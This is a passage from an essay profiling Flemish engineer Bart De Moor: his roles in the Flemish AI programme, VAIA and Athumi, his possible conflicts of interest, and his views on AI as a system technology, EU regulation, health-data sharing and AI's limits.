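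De Moor praised only FAIR, so his praise does not contradict these findings, but he complained about funding for the entire programme. The evaluation makes a good case for more research funding. Its expert panel considered the larger budget FAIR had requested appropriate and proposed adding another 10 per cent, partly for software engineers to turn prototypes into usable tools. The evaluators advised the government to consider an increase within the limits of its budget. They did not make the same case for the company grants, as some existing schemes had attracted too few applicants.

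An unchanged budget is also a cut in real terms, because most of FAIR's money goes to salaries and Belgian wages rise automatically with inflation. The government had provided some extra money to cover these wage increases in the first period.

The evaluators also recommended a review halfway through the second phase, by people more distant from the programme than the international advisory board whose verdict De Moor cited. They preferred policy experts who were less involved in the field.

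### The programme and VAIA since 2025

Diependaele confirmed in his 2025 answer that the government had continued the plan for a second period, from 2024 to 2028, but he gave no amounts. The last confirmed budget is therefore 32 million euros a year, and it is unclear whether the government has raised it for 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, De Roo and colleagues called for an "AI offensive" with more support for research and development, and warned that Flanders was unprepared for autonomous AI agents.

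VAIA applies for a subsidy every year, so its funding is less secure than a five-year plan suggests. Diependaele expected its application for 2026 in the autumn of 2025, when his administration also planned an external evaluation of how VAIA is run, how it spends its money and how well the universities and colleges cooperate in it. The evaluation was also to look ahead to 2030. Van der Graaf and colleagues had already criticised VAIA for having its own steering group, with largely the same organisations as the steering group for the whole plan.

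### Athumi

De Moor's other major public post is at Athumi, a data company that the Flemish government founded in 2022. Its mission is to make more data usable for more companies. De Moor became chairman of the board in 2023, and he and the acting chief executive, Björn De Vidts, signed the foreword to Athumi's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024). In 2023, its first full year, the company separated from the government's digital agency and set up its own organisation.

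Its best-known project was the personal data vault, a secure online store where citizens keep their own data. Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* explains that citizens would decide which organisation could see which data, and for how long. A job applicant could, for instance, show a diploma to an employment agency for a month. Athumi would supply the technology, and citizens would use it through itsme, an existing Belgian identification app. At the launch in 2023, the company wanted 5,000 businesses and a million transactions by the end of the year, according to the IT magazine Computable.

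On 22 October 2026 the newspaper De Tijd reported that Athumi still had no data vaults ready after three years, despite tens of millions of euros in starting capital, and that its losses were mounting. Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026) reproduces the opening of the article, which does not mention De Moor and describes the vault as the dream of Jan Jambon, the former minister-president. The government had founded the company before De Moor became chairman, so the original plan was not necessarily his. But he shares responsibility for the results during his time as chairman, because a board oversees a company's finances and management.

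### Board positions at the end of 2026

De Moor's biographies list many board seats as current, but most of these pages are undated and several give conflicting start dates. For the six main positions, the evidence stops before 2025:

| Position | Start | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman of Athumi | 2023 | Annual report published in 2024 |
| Chairman of VAIA | 2020 | KU Leuven biography from 2023 or later |
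| Chairman of the Capricorn Digital Growth Fund (venture capital) | 2018 or 2020 | Same biography |
| Chairman of Health House (a centre that presents medical technology to the public) | 2015, 2016 or 2017 | Same biography |
| Chairman of the Alamire Foundation (polyphonic music) | 2009 or 2016 | Same biography |
| Board member of VIB (biotechnology) | 1995 | Same biography, which says he "was/is" a member or chair |

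KU Leuven's biography of De Moor is undated, but it mentions his appointment at Athumi, so it dates from 2023 or later. He may still hold all six positions, since retiring as a professor does not in itself end a board membership, but none of them is certain without a source from 2025 or 2026.

### Overlapping interests

De Moor helped design the Flemish AI programme, became chairman of an academy that it funds, and argued publicly for a larger budget. He also took part as a researcher, and KU Leuven's staff page lists both phases of FAIR among his projects. He therefore had a professional interest in the budget he was defending, although the evaluators, who had no such interest, supported part of his case.

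His CVs and university pages list both his work on the programme and his chairmanship of VAIA. He disclosed less in the 2023 chapter where he argued for more money. The report places the chapter among the "reactions from policymakers", and he writes of "our" advisory board and of what "we" found while designing FAIR, so an attentive reader can tell that he was involved. But the byline gives only his university, and he recommends VAIA as an answer to the paradox without mentioning that he chaired it. He also does not say that his own research was part of FAIR.

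Two of his other positions also relate to the programme. VIB is one of the research centres in FAIR, and the Capricorn fund invests in the kind of digital companies that could apply for VLAIO's AI grants. Neither the evaluation summary nor his biographies link a particular grant to his role in either organisation.

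## Public statements on AI

De Moor talks about AI mainly to academic and professional audiences. In November 2023 he spoke in Dublin to the rectors of LERU, a league of European research universities, about uses of AI in science and the policy questions they raise (De Moor, 2023). Three days later he addressed a KVAB symposium in Brussels, and the next day a reading society in Hasselt. The Hasselt talk, *How is Flanders doing in AI?* (De Moor, 2023), reused part of the Dublin talk and added material on the Flemish AI programme and Athumi.

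He also presented VAIA at a hearing on AI in the Flemish Parliament. His website dates the hearing to 6 August 2023, but the parliament is normally in recess then, so that is probably the day he posted the recording.

De Moor seems to appear rarely in the general media. His news page, *Telex (short news)*, runs to August 2024 and lists no newspaper interviews with him, opinion pieces, or radio or television programmes. The closest entry is a June 2023 symposium where he spoke, which is listed alongside the name of the business newspaper De Tijd. In August 2024 he was a guest on *ep26* of inControl, a podcast about control theory. The episode's outline covers almost two hours on his research, including machine learning, and ends with advice on entrepreneurship, but does not include AI policy.

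De Moor sets out his views on AI and society in two texts. He wrote the longer one, *AI in Vlaanderen*, with De Vos and three other colleagues from Leuven and Brussels. The five state under their names that they all work in parts of the Flemish AI programme. KU Leuven numbered the report 23-30, which suggests 2023. However, its latest datable references are from July 2022, and it does not mention ChatGPT, released that November, so they probably wrote most of it before 2023. The other text is De Moor's own chapter in the 2023 KVAB volume by Nowotny and colleagues.

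### AI as the latest system technology

As De Moor acknowledges, the main idea in both texts comes from the WRR, the council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy. In 2021 the WRR described AI as a "system technology", meaning that it changes the whole of society, as electricity and computing did, and that later technologies build on it.

De Moor and colleagues trace the origins of AI back about 300 years. Newton developed the mathematics of moving systems, and Euler, Lagrange and Hamilton developed the mathematics of optimal paths. Steam engines led to thermodynamics, and quantum theory led to the transistor, computers and worldwide networks. AI needs mathematics for its algorithms, chips to run them and networks to collect the data. De Moor adds in his chapter that it also needs a great deal of electricity.

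The authors hope that this history will temper exaggerated expectations. It shows that AI grew out of earlier work, but so did the steam engine, and a technology that develops gradually can still have sudden effects.

Much of the report is about feedback, the basic principle of De Moor's field. One example is the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two balls spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. This keeps the engine at a steady speed, though nobody would call the device intelligent. Power steering and toilet cisterns also compare a measurement with a desired value and act on the difference.

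The authors add learning, optimisation and scale to this. Some algorithms imitate evolution by trying many variations and keeping the best. Others learn from reward and punishment, like a dog learning to fetch a stick. Many minimise some quantity, which the authors compare to physical systems settling into a low-energy state. In a neural network, this quantity is usually the error, meaning how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the network to reduce it.

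The authors conclude that today's AI is mostly automation. They admit that people could never have predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins by hand, but they attribute this breakthrough by DeepMind's AlphaFold system to far-reaching automation too. They therefore prefer the name "assisted intelligence", for technology that supports people's decisions and takes over tedious work. They also suggest "augmented intelligence". De Moor uses a similar term, "assisting intelligence", in the first line of his KVAB chapter.

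The name suits the systems De Moor knows best. In an undated seminar, *Artificial Intelligence Fact or Fiction?*, he presented tools for managing floods on the river Demer, predicting traffic jams, detecting fraud and controlling the blood sugar of patients in intensive care. Most of them give a forecast, a warning or a proposed action to a person who then decides. The name suits AI agents less well, since they can carry out a long series of steps without asking anyone.

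Luc Steels, an AI researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, questions the argument itself in the same KVAB volume. People once thought that playing chess and planning a country's train traffic required intelligence, but changed their minds as soon as a program could do them. Steels considers this an overreaction. Living things are still alive even though biologists can explain them through chemistry, and by the same reasoning AlphaFold could be both automated and intelligent. Steels is also unenthusiastic about today's AI, but he thinks one has to study how a system works internally before deciding whether to call it intelligent.

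### Advice to Flanders

The report ends with six recommendations:

1. Invest in fundamental research.
2. Combine direction from the government with researchers' own initiatives, and fundamental research with research aimed at later applications.
3. Choose niches that matter to Flanders.
4. Bring universities, companies, government and citizens together, and expand education.
5. Deal with the democratic, ethical and legal problems that AI creates.
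6. Set up a Flemish council to study the long-term effects of technology.

The paper bases its first recommendation on history, arguing that many innovations go back to curiosity-driven research. It also lists open questions about AI, such as why an algorithm arrives at a particular answer, how to explain that answer, and what the mathematical foundations of learning are. In some of its historical examples, however, the technology came first. Watt improved the steam engine before anyone understood thermodynamics, and the Wright brothers flew before scientists had worked out aerodynamics. The paper acknowledges this and describes science and technology as a circle in which each drives the other. This supports funding both, but it does not show how much of the money should go to fundamental research.

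The third recommendation responds to the complaint that Europe has no Google or Amazon of its own. The authors think Flanders should specialise in applications instead. They suggest intensive care and cancer treatment, smart networks for water and electricity, the ports and railways, air quality, safety at mass events and cultural heritage. They call the supply of examples inexhaustible, which weakens the advice, because a region that specialises must also leave things out, and they give no rule for choosing what.

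De Moor had been more selective when the Flemish programme began. In *Flanders AI Research* (De Moor, November 2019), he named areas where Flanders could make a difference. One was complex decisions, where "Big Data is not always Good Data" and specialists' knowledge has to make up for what the data lack. Another was AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data. He called AI in central data centres unsustainable and expected it to become distributed. At the end of 2026, the most capable models still run in large data centres, although smaller models run on phones and in factories. His point about specialists' knowledge has held up better in his own field, where measurements are often scarce or noisy.

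On education, the paper cited a survey for the Flemish government in which only a quarter of Flemish companies used AI. The main obstacles were a lack of knowledge and skills, difficulty in recruiting, and uncertainty about what AI would bring in. Flanders and Brussels had more than 1,000 AI vacancies. KU Leuven's advanced master's in AI produced over 300 graduates a year, but the other specialisations were part of engineering or computer science degrees and attracted mostly men. The paper noted a better gender balance in the Netherlands, perhaps because universities there offer separate AI degrees.

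They expect that a diploma will no longer last a whole career, and want people to have a kind of subscription to further training. This is also their answer to fears about jobs. Watt's governor replaced children who had watched the steam pressure and turned the valves, but it also created an industry that made governors. The example shows that new work can appear, though not that it goes to the people who lost the old work. The authors call the ability to learn new skills the best guarantee for those workers, but do not discuss what should happen to people who retrain and still find no job.

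### Deficits, rules and medical data

According to De Moor, system technologies create three kinds of "deficit" in society. The democratic deficit arises because citizens and politicians do not understand a new technology well enough to judge it. The legal deficit arises because parliaments are slow to fill gaps in the law, sometimes reacting only after something has gone wrong. The ethical deficit concerns the choice between the things technology has made possible, since somebody still has to decide whether engineers should build what they know how to build.

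In his KVAB chapter, De Moor adds that poor understanding regularly leads to too much regulation, which can slow innovation. Parliaments can make laws too slowly and also make too many if politicians first ignore a technology and then respond to an incident with rules that are too broad.

De Moor and colleagues direct this criticism mainly at the European Union, which they think prevents the full use of AI by trying too hard to be the best pupil in the class. The company survey in their own report is evidence against this as a general claim, because data protection, unclear liability and ethical concerns seemed to play only a limited part in decisions about AI, and a lack of skills mattered more.

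The authors use medical data as an example. A neural network that diagnoses cancer has to learn from many patients' records, but they write that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and other rules have made sharing these records almost impossible. Most rules require patients to opt in, and few do so of their own accord. The authors would let hospitals share the data unless a patient objects, an opt-out system Belgium already uses for organ donation.

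"Almost impossible" is an exaggeration. The GDPR allows national or EU law to permit scientific research on health data without each patient's consent, subject to safeguards. De Moor's seminar slides include a project with the Leuven university hospital to predict how well a transplanted kidney will work from the patient's earlier measurements. The project started in October 2018, five months after the GDPR took effect. Combining records from many hospitals in several countries is much harder, though, because each may interpret the rules differently.

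An opt-out system also weakens privacy. Patients who do not object may not know they can, and a detailed medical history can identify a person even without a name. The authors reply that privacy and anonymity must be absolutely guaranteed, and that adequate technical solutions exist. In one solution sketched in the slides, hospitals, doctors and patients at home keep their own data. In the usual version of this method, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them.

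This makes leaks less likely but does not rule them out. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from such changes. Further protection is possible but usually reduces accuracy, and the technology cannot offer an absolute guarantee. Patients may also care about who uses their data and why, even if nobody can identify them. The comparison with organ donation does not hold here, because a donated organ goes to one patient, usually after the donor's death, whereas companies and researchers can copy data and use them for decades while the patient is alive.

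The EU has since largely adopted the approach the authors wanted. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, lets researchers and companies apply to use health data for purposes including training AI. They do not need each patient's consent, but patients can opt out without giving a reason. Users receive anonymised data, or data without names if they show they need more detail, and must work in a secure environment. They may not use the data for advertising or to disadvantage anyone in insurance or employment. The regulation thus settles which purposes are allowed, a question the authors had left open. Most of its rules on such use apply only from March 2029, so it is too early to know how many people will opt out.

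The EU's AI Act was still being negotiated when De Moor and his colleagues wrote, and it became law in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The proposed delay lends some support to complaints about how the EU introduces its rules, but it does not show that the act had blocked useful medical AI.

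### What AI can and cannot do

The claims about AI's limits have held up less well. De Moor and colleagues contrasted the human brain, which can learn and has "learned to learn", with AI systems that developers still had to program from the top down. They also thought a newborn foal was many times more intelligent than the most advanced Tesla.

The claim about programming was already doubtful when they made it. It fits poorly with their own description of algorithms that learn from examples and rewards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) had also shown that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. This is a limited form of learning to learn. The authors were still right that a brain keeps changing as it learns, whereas what a language model picks up in this way does not normally change the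 model.

By 2026 such models could do far more than follow a program written for the task. Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's model Claude translated a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, under one engineer's supervision. This can still be called automation, but the word then includes work that used to require skilled programmers. The foal may still be better at moving around an unfamiliar field, which is a different ability.

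De Moor also wrote in his KVAB chapter that AI will never deliver many of the miracle solutions users hope for. He did not name these solutions, so nobody can check the prediction. It was a good warning for a hospital or company about to spend money on AI in 2023, but "never" is a strong claim about a technology that has changed so much since.

Steels's chapter in Nowotny and colleagues is more specific, so it is easier to test. He warned that AI developers compete for high scores on fixed tests, while real situations keep changing. A sticker or some dirt on a traffic sign can mislead an image recognition system. He also recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but there was a shortage of radiologists in 2023.

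The evidence from 2026 partly supports him. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, including on slightly different versions of a question. But AI has proved useful in hospitals. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. The AI helped the radiologists rather than replacing them, which is close to what De Moor means by assisted intelligence.

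Steels and De Moor both want more fundamental research and distrust exaggerated claims, but they differ on policy. De Moor wants to help more organisations use AI and to remove obstacles such as the opt-in rule. Steels objects to the pressure to spread AI aggressively through society while its limitations are poorly understood.

### Surveillance, weapons and control

*AI in Vlaanderen* mostly describes risks from how people might use AI. For example, a government could use facial recognition to identify traffic offenders automatically and then take away their "social credits", so that they could no longer get a loan. It also mentions early proposals to let AI do some of the work of courts.

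De Moor and his co-authors expected an arms race in AI and cybersecurity, if one had not already begun. They did not consider this unique to AI, since chemistry, nuclear physics and biology had also produced weapons. They thought Flanders might have to give up its "too naive" belief that it could simply refuse to take part. They called for a wider debate in society and parliament, but did not say whether Flanders should develop military AI, restrict its export or do something else.

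Neither text discusses the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. This is surprising, because *AI in Vlaanderen* refers to two authors who wrote about it. One is Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure it has the right goal. The other is Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* deals with how to keep AI under human control. De Moor and his colleagues cite Wiener for early concerns about automation and recommend Russell's book as a guide to the state of AI.

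Other contributors to the KVAB volume did discuss doomsday scenarios. In the introduction, Ine Van Hoyweghen mentioned the open letters of 2023 that warned of a loss of control over civilisation, but thought they distracted from present harms such as discrimination and disinformation. Yves Moreau, a colleague of De Moor's at KU Leuven, also found such scenarios of limited use. He was more worried that people would gradually hand over their decisions to machines, and asked whether such a society would still need humans in the long run.

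Nothing De Moor has published since shows that he has changed his mind, though he may have. The latest lecture in his *10 Most Recent Talks*, on 5 March 2025, was titled "AI als nieuwe systeemtechnologie", the same description of AI he used in 2023. None of the other titles from 2024 onwards refers to the risks of AI.
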